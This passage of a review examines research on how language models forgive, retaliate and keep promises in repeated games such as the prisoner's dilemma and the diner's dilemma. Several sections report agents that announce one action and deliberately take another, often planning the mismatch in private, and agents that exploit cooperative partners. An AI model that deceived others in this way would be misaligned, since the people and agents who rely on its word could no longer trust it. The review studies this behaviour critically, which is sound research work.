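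With these payoffs, as in the donation game, forgiveness is safe only up to a limit. Suppose a player always returns cooperation and forgives a fraction q of defections, and its partner alternates between defecting and cooperating. The partner earns 5 points whenever it defects, because it cooperated the round before, and an average of 3q in the round after that. It therefore averages (5 + 3q)/2 points a round, which is more than the 3 points from steady cooperation when q is above one third. In the last tournament, GPT-4o mini and Claude were above this limit and Gemini was well below it. Claude still finished with five copies, one more than it started with, so its opponents don't seem to have exploited it very effectively. GPT-4o mini fell to three. A model that reads the whole record might stop forgiving a partner that kept alternating.

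The tournament with a 75% chance of ending after each round shows that an overall cooperation rate is a poor measure of retaliation. Compared with mutual cooperation, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 2 points at once, then loses 2 points in each later round of mutual defection. But a match has only a third of a round left on average, so the threat of retaliation can't deter anyone. Gemini cooperated in 2.2% of its moves and defected even after mutual cooperation, so its defections were not retaliation.

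In one tournament, GPT-4o mini cooperated in 95.7% of its moves, and Payne and Alloui-Cros describe it as an unconditional cooperator. But when its partner had defected and the match continued, it cooperated only 17% of the time. They count five retaliations, which implies only about six such cases. Most matches ended after one or two rounds, so the overall rate mainly reflects GPT-4o mini's opening moves. In the last tournament, its overall rate was also 95.7%, but it cooperated after nearly half of the defections.

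Payne and Alloui-Cros also had two language models classify a tenth of the nearly 32,000 rationales, including some from two tournaments with older Google and OpenAI models. Where both classifiers gave the same label, about 95% of the Google models' rationales and about 76% of the OpenAI models' mentioned how long the game might last. The researchers argue that this reasoning influenced the moves, since Gemini adapted much more than OpenAI's models to the chance that the game would end. The difference is suggestive, but a model could also choose a move for other reasons and then give a plausible explanation.

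Singh and colleagues avoided the problem of mixed opponents by scripting a cooperative partner to start defecting. The models' cooperation rate dropped by about 20% as soon as the partner defected, then slowly rose again. The results are hard to use because the paper does not name the models, and its forgiveness and retaliation rates cover only classical strategies. Those rates also include a forgiveness of zero for always-cooperate, which contradicts the definition.

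The paper's comparison with ten human players is also unclear. After a switch, people took 5.4 rounds to adjust and the best model took 3.7, but the introduction describes the models as slower. People cooperated in 62.3% of moves after the switch and the model in 66.8%, but the conclusion describes people as more cooperative in the long run.

### Averages that look human

Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) made a larger comparison with people in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*. They gave six models a version of a prisoner's dilemma experiment that Pedro Dal Bó published in 2005. Depending on the game, the players knew either the number of rounds or only the probability that the game would continue after each round.

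When that probability was 75%, people cooperated in 37.6% of their moves and the models in 37.8%. The match is misleading because the models' individual rates varied widely. Only GPT-4o, at 36.6%, was close to the human rate. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated 0.8% of the time, o1 4.3%, DeepSeek-V3 13.5%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 65.9% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 98.7%.

The models also responded less to the prospect of further rounds. When the probability of another round rose from 50% to 75%, people's cooperation rose from 27.4% to 37.6%, while the models' average fell slightly, from 38.4% to 37.8%. This matters because a threat of retaliation works only on a player who gives weight to later rounds.

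Zheng and colleagues did not report how often players cooperated immediately after a partner defected. DeepSeek-R1 and o1 would have provided little data on this, because they almost never cooperated and so rarely had a partner defect while they were cooperating. The Harvard experiment with noisy games remains the better source on adults, but none of these studies tested language models with its procedure. Showing that a model forgives more or less readily than people do would require testing both against the same defections.

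### A defection in round 6 and a conciliatory move in round 7

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) inserted a defection into a game between two copies of Google's Gemini Pro. They played a Cournot game, in which firms choose how much to produce and higher total output lowers the price. Each unit earns a profit of 15 minus the two firms' combined output. If both firms produce 5 units, neither can gain by changing its output alone, and each earns 25. If both produce only 3.75, each earns about 28.1.

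The agents started at 5 units each. One cut its output to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and by round 5 both produced 3.75. In round 6 the environment set the second agent's output to 5.625, the most profitable defection against a firm producing 3.75. This raises the defector's profit to about 31.6 and cuts the other's to about 21.1.

The first agent responded by raising its output to 5. In round 7, the environment set the partner's output to 2.5, well below the cooperative level, and the first agent returned to 3.75. It did not exploit the conciliatory move, although it would have earned more by producing 6.25 if the partner had stayed at 2.5. Such a move reduces the partner's own earnings, just as apologizing reduces the apologizer's payoff in the agreement models.

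Because output can take any value, this game can separate self-protection from punishment, which the prisoner's dilemma can't. The most profitable reply to an output of 5.625 is about 4.69. Producing 5 instead would reduce the agent's profit by 0.1 and its partner's by a further 1.8. Yao and colleagues interpret the extra output as punishment. However, the game had also started at 5, which is the most profitable output for an agent that expects its partner to produce 5. The agent may therefore have gone back to ordinary competition without aiming to hurt its partner.

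The researchers support their reading by fitting two weights to the agent's moves, one for the partner's profit and one for the gap between the two outputs. These weights are weaker evidence than the moves themselves. A single output can't determine both weights, so they assume the first had dropped to zero for the retaliation. For the return to cooperation, they report values of 1 and 0, which don't satisfy their own equation when the outputs are 3.75 and 2.5.

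Even these results support only a modest conclusion, because Yao and colleagues show one sequence of moves and the agent may have been following instructions. The cooperative prompt they print, which is for another game in the same study, includes instructions to match a partner who cooperates and punish one who exploits the agent. If the prompt for the Cournot game contained similar advice, the experiment showed that the model can apply tit-for-tat when told to. Cooperation also weakened near the end of the game. One agent raised its output to 4.5 in round 9, and in the final round an agent produced 5.25, the most profitable reply to 4.5.

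### How much of the past the prompt shows

A single conciliatory move may have less effect when the prompt also shows a long list of older defections. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds and varied how many earlier rounds each copy could see, from none to 80. They tested seven models that anyone can download. The four games were the prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a public goods game in which players contribute to a shared fund, and the traveler's dilemma, in which both players do well if they make high claims but each can gain by undercutting the other.

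More history reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the other 10, cooperation stayed at or above 95%. The table gives examples.

| Model and game | 2 rounds visible | 5 rounds | 20 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92.1% | 36.2% | 16.7% | 20.6% |
| Mistral-7B, prisoner's dilemma | 96.9% | 93.6% | 94.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
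| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 75.4% | 50.4% | 13.1% | 4.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout, public goods | 82.6% | 71.3% | 64.5% | 45.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, public goods | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation collapsed only for GPT-OSS-20B. Five of the seven models almost always cooperated once they could see at least one earlier round. Liu and colleagues call such cases immune to the curse, but these models' partners almost never defected, so the results provide almost no evidence of how the models would respond to a defection. They would not necessarily be patient, since GPT-OSS-120B cooperated perfectly in one game but its cooperation collapsed almost completely in another.

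According to the researchers, the collapse starts with a stray defection, which can occur because the models choose their words partly at random. The partner retaliates, and both moves remain in the record. If the prompt shows only two rounds, the episode soon disappears from it. If it shows 80, defections can accumulate, and each one makes another more likely. The longer-memory strategies of Glynatsi and colleagues avoid this because they respond less strongly to each remembered defection as memory gets longer. A model that didn't weaken its response in this way would retaliate far too much when it could see many rounds.

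Liu and colleagues tested the explanation by pairing players with long and short memories. In a trust game between two Llama 4 Scout players, the one that saw two rounds cooperated 28 percentage points more often than the one that saw 80. In a public goods game with one short-memory player and two long-memory players, the gap for GPT-OSS-20B was 33 points. They call the long-memory players grudge-holders, though the players differed only in how much text they received.

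Another test kept the prompt at 80 rounds but replaced the oldest 78 with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation in the trust game rose substantially in all five models tested, though it rose less when more of the real history remained. Prompt length was therefore not the main cause of the low cooperation. The two latest rounds were always real, so the models must have been responding to earlier moves.

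This result is less strange than the word "curse" suggests, because the invented records remove old defections and describe a partner with a nearly perfect history. Anyone who cooperates conditionally should trust that partner more. It is troubling, though, that two copies of the same model produced such a bad history in real play.

Asking models to reason step by step often lowered cooperation. In the game where reasoning hurt cooperation most for Llama 3.3 70B, the model cooperated 100% of the time without reasoning and 6.9% of the time with it, with 80 rounds visible. The largest drops for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Gemma 3 12B were 77 and 65 percentage points. Typical effects were smaller for all three models.

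With more history, the models mentioned betrayal and risk in their reasoning about as often as before, but they mentioned trust and mutual benefit less often (57% less in GPT-OSS-20B). Liu and colleagues conclude that the models give less weight to future benefits and do not become more vindictive. Word counts can't fully support that conclusion, because a model that had decided to defect for any reason would also have less need to write about trust.

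### When a model misreads retaliation

In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) tested whether a model's written reasoning influences its moves. They stopped the reasoning after every sentence and asked the model what kind of opponent it faced and what it would do. The model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five opponents: always-cooperate, always-defect, a random player, tit-for-tat and grim. The prompt gave Axelrod's payoffs, showed the last ten rounds and put the chance of another round at 70%.

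The model's answers about its opponent tended to settle before its answers about its own move. Removing a sentence from its reasoning also changed its later predictions, so at least some of the reasoning affected them. According to Tirapongprasert and colleagues, the model forms a view of the opponent and then chooses a move based on that view. It seldom corrects a mistaken view once it has settled on one.

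The model had the most trouble with tit-for-tat. It gave cooperation, the best reply, a probability of 71% before reasoning but only 35% after. Over the thirty rounds, its average probability of defecting rose from 55% to 73%. As mutual defections accumulated, it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for always-defect. In nearly 95% of the rounds where its final identification of tit-for-tat was wrong, it had identified the strategy correctly earlier in its reasoning.

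The experiment inserts no betrayals, and partners playing tit-for-tat or grim open with cooperation and defect only after the model has. The model therefore misread retaliation for its own defection as hostility. In one round that Tirapongprasert and colleagues examined closely, the model considered whether its opponent was trying to punish or exploit it. Words related to exploitation appeared in a readout of the model's internal activity 605 tokens, or fragments of text, before they appeared in its reasoning.

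The model sometimes had good reason to cooperate after mutual defection. If the ten visible rounds contain only mutual defections, tit-for-tat and always-defect look identical, and the model has to cooperate once to learn which it faces. It loses 1 point by doing so. Against always-defect it gains nothing in return, but against tit-for-tat it restores cooperation and earns 2 extra points in each later round. With a 70% chance of continuing after each round, an average of 2.33 rounds remain, so the expected gain against tit-for-tat is about 4.7 points. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if the probability that the opponent is playing tit-for-tat is above about 21%. In the last ten rounds, the model gave tit-for-tat an average probability of 43%, though this average combines games in which it was nearly sure of tit-for-tat with games in which it had ruled it out.

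In one game against an always-cooperate opponent, the same model cooperated for seven rounds, then defected for the remaining 23. Identifying the opponent better made the model more likely to exploit it, and its average probability of defecting reached 98% in the last ten rounds. Defecting is the best reply to an opponent that never retaliates, and selfish gradient learners also defect when their partners are too forgiving.

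### Fine-tuning for cooperation

Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a narrower task, can make it cooperate more. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning from the public goods game, selected for attention to long-term benefits. With 80 rounds visible, cooperation in that game rose from 50.3% to 99.9%. It also rose in three games absent from the examples: the trust game (34.8% to 100%), the traveler's dilemma (16.6% to 95.9%) and the prisoner's dilemma (85.3% to 100%).

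They regard this as evidence that looking ahead protects cooperation. But 98% of the chosen examples ended in a cooperative move, so the model may have learned mainly to cooperate. It also cooperated in the other games, where the moves have different names, so it is less likely to have simply copied a label. It could still have a general habit of picking whichever move looks cooperative.

The fine-tuned model played copies of itself, and Liu and colleagues report no test against a partner scripted to defect. Without such a test, it is unclear whether the model cooperates unconditionally or would eventually retaliate against a defector. In the traveler's dilemma, cooperation still collapsed in 12% to 25% of runs at some memory lengths, so the training did not make cooperation unconditional in every setting.

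In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi fine-tuned a model by reinforcement learning with moral rewards. One of these penalises defecting against a partner who has just cooperated. On its own, this penalty does not determine how the model responds to a defection, because tit-for-tat, grim and always-cooperate all avoid the penalty against a partner who has always cooperated.

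A second reward, the sum of both players' payoffs, does favour cooperation in any single round. With Axelrod's numbers, switching from defection to cooperation raises the sum from 2 to 5 if the partner defects, and from 5 to 6 if the partner cooperates. A model that maximised the sum in each round would therefore always cooperate, even after a defection. A model that maximised it over the whole game might still learn to retaliate if that made its partner cooperate more later, as can happen with the reciprocal learners. Knowing which reward was used is therefore not enough to predict how the trained model will respond to a defection.

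### The same game in different words

All of these results come from particular prompts. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked how much a result can change when only the game's presentation varies. They used a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs and ran each version 30 times. Their main model was GPT-5.2, and they checked the results with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2.

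In one comparison, the prompt described the player as strategic and intent on maximising its payoff, using plain prose, a bulleted list or a table. Changing only this format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by as much as 76 percentage points and another model's by just 1 point. Some models may therefore be robust to such changes, but a researcher can't assume so without testing each one.

The experiment by Zheng and colleagues gives a similar reason for caution, because the models responded differently to two descriptions of the same game. One description said the game would continue with a probability of zero, and the other said it would last one round. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated 100% of the time with the first description and 37.5% with the second. For all six models together, the rates were 33.3% and 16.2%. People cooperated at nearly the same rate with both, 9.2% and 10.3%.

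A model's cooperation rate can change a lot without the model becoming more or less forgiving. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate in every round if both open with cooperation, and defect in every round if both open with defection. The cooperation rate differs by 100 percentage points, but p and q, which describe how a player responds to its partner's last move, are the same. Ye and colleagues measured average payoffs and overall cooperation, so a change in the opening move could account for some of what they found. To measure forgiveness, an experimenter would have to insert the same defection under each version of the prompt and count how often the model cooperates in the next round.

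The safest conclusion for now is that language models tend to retaliate against defection, though Claude 3 Haiku is an exception. Models from different companies have retaliated in games with different rules and prompts, including GPT-4 in short repeated games, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in tournaments, and Gemini Pro in the Cournot game.

The more specific findings are less secure. Payne and Alloui-Cros gave all their models identical prompts, so wording alone can't explain why Gemini forgave less than GPT-4o mini, but another wording might narrow or reverse the difference. The effect of memory appeared in several models and games, and the results with invented histories are good evidence that the recorded moves caused it. Ye and colleagues list how a prompt presents past play among the design choices that need auditing, so the size of the memory effect may depend on the record's format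 as well as its length. The forgiveness rates are the least secure, because GPT-4o mini's ranged from 16% to 47% with the same prompt and the same chance of the game ending.

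## Language models that announce what they will do

In the repeated games where language models retaliated, neither the models nor their partners had promised anything. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let models announce each move before making it. In every round, each agent first writes a private plan of the action it intends to take and what it will tell the others. The agents then make public announcements in turn, so later agents can see what earlier ones announced. Finally, each agent reads all the announcements and chooses its action, which doesn't have to match what it announced.

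After the round, the agents learn what everyone did. Each agent gives every other agent a trust score from 1 (certain to defect or lie) to 5 (reliably follows through) and writes a short assessment. The scores and assessment go into the prompt for its next private plan.

The experiment used three models, six games and groups of five agents that played ten rounds. It had 126 conditions, with 20 trials of each condition. In 18 conditions all five agents ran the same model, and in the other 108 the group mixed two models. The table shows how often agents in the single-model groups did not do what they had announced.

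| Game | What each player chooses | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | A cheap or an expensive dish, with the bill split equally | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol bar | Whether to go to a bar that is fun only if fewer than half go | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Tragedy of the commons | How many fish to take from a lake that can collapse | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
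| Volunteer's dilemma | Whether to do a task that someone has to do | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Public goods | How many tokens to put into a shared fund | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Weakest link | How much effort to make when the lowest effort sets the reward | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude's perfect record in the weakest-link game is less impressive because it had no reason to break its word. All five agents announced the highest effort, 5, and then chose it, so an agent that dropped to 4 would have cut its own payoff from 5 to 4.

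### A broken announcement is not always a defection

Shi and colleagues count any mismatch between what a model announces and what it does as a broken commitment. This definition is broader than that of a breach, which must be a defection.

The diner's dilemma shows the difference. Five diners split the bill equally. The expensive dish is worth 10 and costs 8, and the cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. A diner who switches to the expensive dish gains 5 in enjoyment and raises each diner's share of the bill by 1.20. The switch therefore gains that diner 3.80, but each diner earns only 2 if all five order the expensive dish, compared with 3 if they all order the cheap one.

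GPT and Llama agents broke nearly all their announcements in this game. The GPT agents announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, which is a breach, and earned 2.00 each. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, so they cooperated in almost every round and earned 2.99 each.

Agents can also be honest about defecting. Claude agents ordered the expensive dish in both rounds. They broke every announcement in the first round but only 6% in the second, because by then they usually announced that they would order it.

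The single-model groups in the public goods game come closest to showing how agents respond after everyone has broken a promise. Each player has 5 tokens, and the average payoff is 5 plus half of the average contribution. In the first round, every Claude agent broke its announcement and contributed nothing. In the second, they still contributed nothing, but 83% of them announced this truthfully. Contributions then rose slowly, to about 2.1 tokens each in the last round. GPT agents began almost as dishonestly and became just as honest, but their contributions peaked at about one token in the second round and then fell to nearly zero. Claude's groups therefore partly rebuilt cooperation after the broken promises, while GPT's didn't. However, everyone had broken their word, so these groups don't show how an agent responds when it keeps its word and others don't.

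Most mismatches already appeared in the private plan. In the conditions with the most broken announcements, more than 90% did, so those agents weren't reacting to anything they heard in that round. The exception was GPT in the volunteer's dilemma, where only 4.5% of broken announcements were in the plan. It may often have dropped an offer to volunteer after seeing that others had offered. Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect the process that produces the action. The prompt also asks separately what the agent will do and what it will say, which could suggest that the two may differ.

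### What the exploited agents did next

In the mixed groups, some agents kept their partners' bills down and got little in return. The clearest case is a single Llama agent playing the diner's dilemma with four agents of another model.

The payoffs show how often each model ordered the cheap dish. All five diners pay the same share, so two diners' payoffs differ in a round only if one has the dish worth 5 more. An average gap of 1.55 means that the Llama agent's rate of ordering the cheap dish was 31 percentage points higher than the others'. The size of the payoffs implies that the others almost never ordered it. Shi and colleagues also report how often one agent's action matched another's announcement. The last two rows of this table are approximate figures calculated from these match rates and the payoffs. In these groups the Llama agent announced first.

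| | Llama among four GPT agents | Llama among four Claude agents |
|---|---|---|
| Llama agent's average payoff | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| Other agents' average payoff | 2.37 | 2.62 |
| Announcements that the other agents broke | 79% | 14% |
| Rounds in which the Llama agent ordered cheaply | 31% | 52% |
| The same, when another agent had announced the cheap dish | 39% | 74% |
| The same, when another agent had announced the expensive dish | Almost never | 48% |

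Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to Llama treating announcements as binding, while GPT and Claude treat them as cheap talk. In game theory, cheap talk means messages that neither lower the sender's payoff nor commit the sender to anything.

The table supports this only in part. The Llama agent ordered the cheap dish more often when another agent had announced that it would do so. But among GPT agents, it went along with such announcements only 39% of the time, too rarely to suggest that it treated them as binding. Among Claude agents, false promises can't explain most of the loss, because those agents usually told the truth about ordering the expensive dish, and the Llama agent still ordered the cheap one about half the time.

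Claude's actions matched the Llama agent's announcements 80% of the time, while the Llama agent's actions matched Claude's announcements only 55% of the time. Claude always ordered the expensive dish, and the Llama agent usually announced that dish, so the higher rate doesn't mean Claude was following instructions.

According to the paper, these gaps appear in the first round and last for all ten, but the figures it gives for this are ten-round averages, which can't show whether a gap narrowed. Still, the Llama agent can fall behind by at most 5 points in a round, so a bad start alone can't explain an average gap of 2.60. The agent would have to be the only one ordering cheaply in more than five rounds. The Llama agent did worse when it announced last, after seeing everyone else's announcements, earning 0.23 among GPT agents and −0.10 among Claude agents.

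Llama agents also kept cooperating when they were in the majority. A lone GPT agent that announced last never ordered the cheap dish and earned 6.31 a round, while the four Llama agents ordered it about 90% of the time. The Llama agents would have gained little by all defecting, since each diner gets 2.00 when all five order the expensive dish, and each cheap diner gets 1.80 when only one does. However, any one of them could have gained 3.80 by switching alone. When GPT announced first, it ordered the cheap dish in about two thirds of rounds.

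One published result shows the opposite. In groups of two Llama agents and three GPT agents, the Llama agents earn 2.85 more than the GPT agents. This may be a labelling error. In the bar game, with two GPT agents and three Llama agents, GPT reportedly breaks 93% of its announcements and Llama 43%, the reverse of every other group that mixes those models. The results for groups where only one agent runs a different model look more reliable.

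The gaps also don't appear in every game. In the public goods game they were at most 0.45, and Shi and colleagues expect large gaps mainly where one player's cooperation directly benefits another player who doesn't cooperate in return.

### Low trust and the next move

Llama agents among GPT agents gave very low trust scores, so they seem to have noticed the defections. The Llama agent that announced last gave an average score of 1.26 in the first five rounds and 1.19 in the last five, close to the lowest possible. Over those ten rounds, it ordered cheaply 58% of the time.

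Agents also grew more trusting of partners that exploited them. The Llama agent that announced first among Claude agents gave them trust scores averaging 2.08 in the first half and 3.27 in the second. When a lone Claude agent announced last among four Llama agents, their trust in it rose from 2.90 to 4.19, although it ordered the expensive dish in about 88% of rounds. Claude was fairly honest in both cases, which the scores seem to reflect. The average score was only 1.07 in the all-Llama groups, where agents cooperated almost perfectly but announced the opposite.

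A trust score in this experiment therefore poorly predicts whether an agent expects cooperation, and is even worse at predicting whether it will cooperate. The prompts may partly explain this. The prompt for the private plan includes the trust scores, but the prompt for the final action includes only the rules, the current announcements, and the agent's own plan and announcement, so an earlier breach can affect the action only if the agent's plan takes it into account.

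Shi and colleagues also describe groups of Claude and GPT agents that stopped making false announcements by the fourth round and came to trust each other while all ordered the expensive dish. This description fits the groups with one GPT agent and four Claude agents, which broke 21% and 10% of their announcements over the whole game when the GPT agent announced first. It can't be right for the groups with one Claude agent and four GPT agents, which broke 44% and 66% when the Claude agent announced first. Agents that were honest from the fourth round on could have broken at most 30% of their announcements.

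### Keeping a commitment or failing to adapt

The lone Llama agent that announced first broke 47% of its announcements among GPT agents and 55% among Claude agents. This is strong evidence that it doesn't reliably keep its commitments, even though it goes on ordering the cheap dish beside four defectors. Ordering the cheap dish breaks its word if it announced the expensive one.

The three checks for telling commitment apart from other causes of forgiveness don't help much here, because the experiment wasn't designed for them. Agents made announcements in every condition, so there is no condition without a promise for comparison. Agents' moves were always carried out as chosen, so no defection was an accident. The GPT and Claude agents never returned to the cheap dish long enough to show whether the Llama agent would have responded.

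The Llama agent's behavior is better described as a failure to adapt. It kept losing to the same partners and, at least among GPT agents, rated them untrustworthy in its written assessments. A strong tendency to pick the cooperative action would produce much the same record, even without any view about what announcements mean, and the results from all-Llama groups suggest that the model has this tendency in the diner's dilemma.

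### Who gains from a broken promise

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, sorts broken promises by their effects. Nine models played the same six games once each, in groups of three to five. The researchers wrote the announcements themselves and told each model what it and the others had announced. On average, a model chose a different action from the one in its announcement in 56.6% of cases.

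A broken promise counts as win-win if the model gains and the group doesn't lose, selfish if the model gains at the group's expense, altruistic if the group gains and the model doesn't, and sabotaging if neither gains. These gains and losses are worked out assuming that the other players do what they announced.

| Type of broken promise | Example | How often models took it when it was available |
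|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Going to a half-empty bar after announcing a night at home | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Ordering the expensive dish after announcing the cheap one | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Leaving fish in the lake so that it doesn't collapse | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Dropping out as the only volunteer | 19.3% |

Models broke promises much more readily when nobody else would suffer. "Altruistic" overstates some of these cases, because the label includes choices where the model gives up nothing. Suppose the limit for five fishermen is 15 fish, four of them have announced 15 in total, and the model has announced 2. If they all catch what they announced, the lake will collapse and everyone will get zero. The model can save the lake by catching nothing, and it still gets zero.

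The classification also helps explain the all-Llama groups. A Llama agent that announced the expensive dish but ordered a cheaper one gave up 3.80 and saved the other four a total of 4.80, so its broken promise was altruistic, judged by payoffs alone.

Shi and colleagues used another model to rate 20,428 broken promises in one-shot games for signs that the model that made the promise knew it was breaking it. For most models, the brief reasons they gave usually showed little or no awareness. This seems to conflict with the repeated games, where models' private plans usually described the mismatch between announcement and action in advance. The difference is probably due to the prompts, since models in the repeated games were asked for a plan covering both announcement and action, while models in the one-shot games were asked only for an action and a brief reason.

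A model's willingness to break an assigned announcement doesn't imply that it would probably break its own, though the researchers argue that it does. A model told "you publicly announced" something didn't choose to announce it, so an agent that kept only the promises it had made itself would look dishonest in this test. The study also doesn't test how anyone responds to a breach, because each game ends after one action.

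### When messages raise cooperation

Announcements can still increase cooperation when nobody enforces them. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, let four agents send each other one word before a stag hunt, a game in which players do best if they all hunt the stag but a player who hunts it alone gets nothing. Cooperation rose from 0% to 96.7% in groups of four different models, and from 52.2% to 100% in groups of two pairs from the same model families.

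Promises in the stag hunt are easy to keep because a hunter who expects the others to hunt the stag has no reason to do anything else. The same researchers also tested messages in a ten-round public goods game where players could pay to punish each other. The result depended on how much the shared fund multiplied contributions.

| Multiplier | Messages | Share of tokens contributed | Average payoff |
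|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | No | 48% | 184.4 |
| 1.6 | Yes | 71% | 127.5 |
| 4.0 | No | 55% | 457.9 |
| 4.0 | Yes | 100% | 480.0 |

If the four players share the fund equally, a multiplier of 4 returns each contributed token to its owner in full, so a player loses nothing by keeping a promise to contribute. With a multiplier of 1.6, the owner gets back only 0.4 of each token. Messages raised contributions in both versions but lowered payoffs in the version with the 1.6 multiplier. Madmoun and Lahlou write that agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. Exploitation only moves tokens from one player to another, so punishment presumably caused most of the drop in average payoffs. The averages don't show whether agents punished a low contribution more severely when it followed a promise to contribute.

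In the prisoner's dilemma, where an agent always scores higher in a given round by breaking a promise to cooperate than by keeping it, the effect of messages varies by model. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) reports that when agents could communicate, Llama 4 Maverick cooperated more steadily, but GPT-4o cooperated slightly less.

In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), one exchange with a chatbot before a repeated prisoner's dilemma raised people's cooperation from 49% to 84%. Players almost always kept promises to cooperate but carried out threats to punish only about half the time. A player who has threatened to punish defection keeps their word by retaliating, which reverses the usual contrast between retaliation and keeping a commitment. Forgiveness after a threat is therefore not evidence that a player keeps commitments.

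### A scripted defection, but no promise

None of the studies above tests whether a prior promise changes a model's response to the same scripted defection. The experiments with announcements don't script a breach.

The closest study is *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told two copies of a model how the last round of a prisoner's dilemma had gone, for example that one had defected and the other had cooperated. Each copy could then apologise. After seeing whether the other had apologised, each chose its next move. The table shows what happened after one copy had defected and apologised.

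| Model | Defector cooperated next | Injured agent cooperated next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

The last column gives estimated rates of forgiveness after an apology, which range from about a fifth to three quarters. When the Claude defector didn't apologise, the injured copy cooperated 46% of the time, 30 points less than when it did. The apology may not have caused this difference, because the copies chose when to apologise and may have done so in situations that favoured cooperation anyway. GPT-5.5 and Gemini defectors almost always apologised, so there are too few cases without an apology to make the same comparison.

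An apology was also a weak sign of what an agent would do. Mistral agents often apologised after their partner had defected against *them*. In the version with no earlier history and no payment, both copies apologised in all 30 such games and then defected in every one.

In a second experiment, the apologiser could take over some of the other's penalty points. After a one-sided defection, both copies went on to cooperate when GPT-5.5 or Gemini took over points, but not when Claude or Mistral did. Unlike the costly apologies in the evolutionary models, the transfer had no further effect on the score because the game ended after the next move, so the language models were responding to the gesture.

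This design would need only a small change to test promises. In one version, the model would be told that both agents had announced cooperation before the partner defected. In a second, it would be told that neither had announced anything. In a third, it would be told that they had exchanged messages unrelated to the game, to check whether talking alone makes a model more cooperative. Given the doubts about assigned announcements, having the model write its own would be better still.

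The test would also need more games. Ufeoshi and colleagues ran 30 per model for each outcome in the version without history. With a forgiveness rate near 50%, 30 games in each version would reliably detect only differences of about 36 percentage points or more. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 400 games in each. Even then, the result would apply only to short games with stated payoffs. No agents in these experiments did real work, where a broken promise might be a late delivery or a missing file and the wronged agent could complain to a person.
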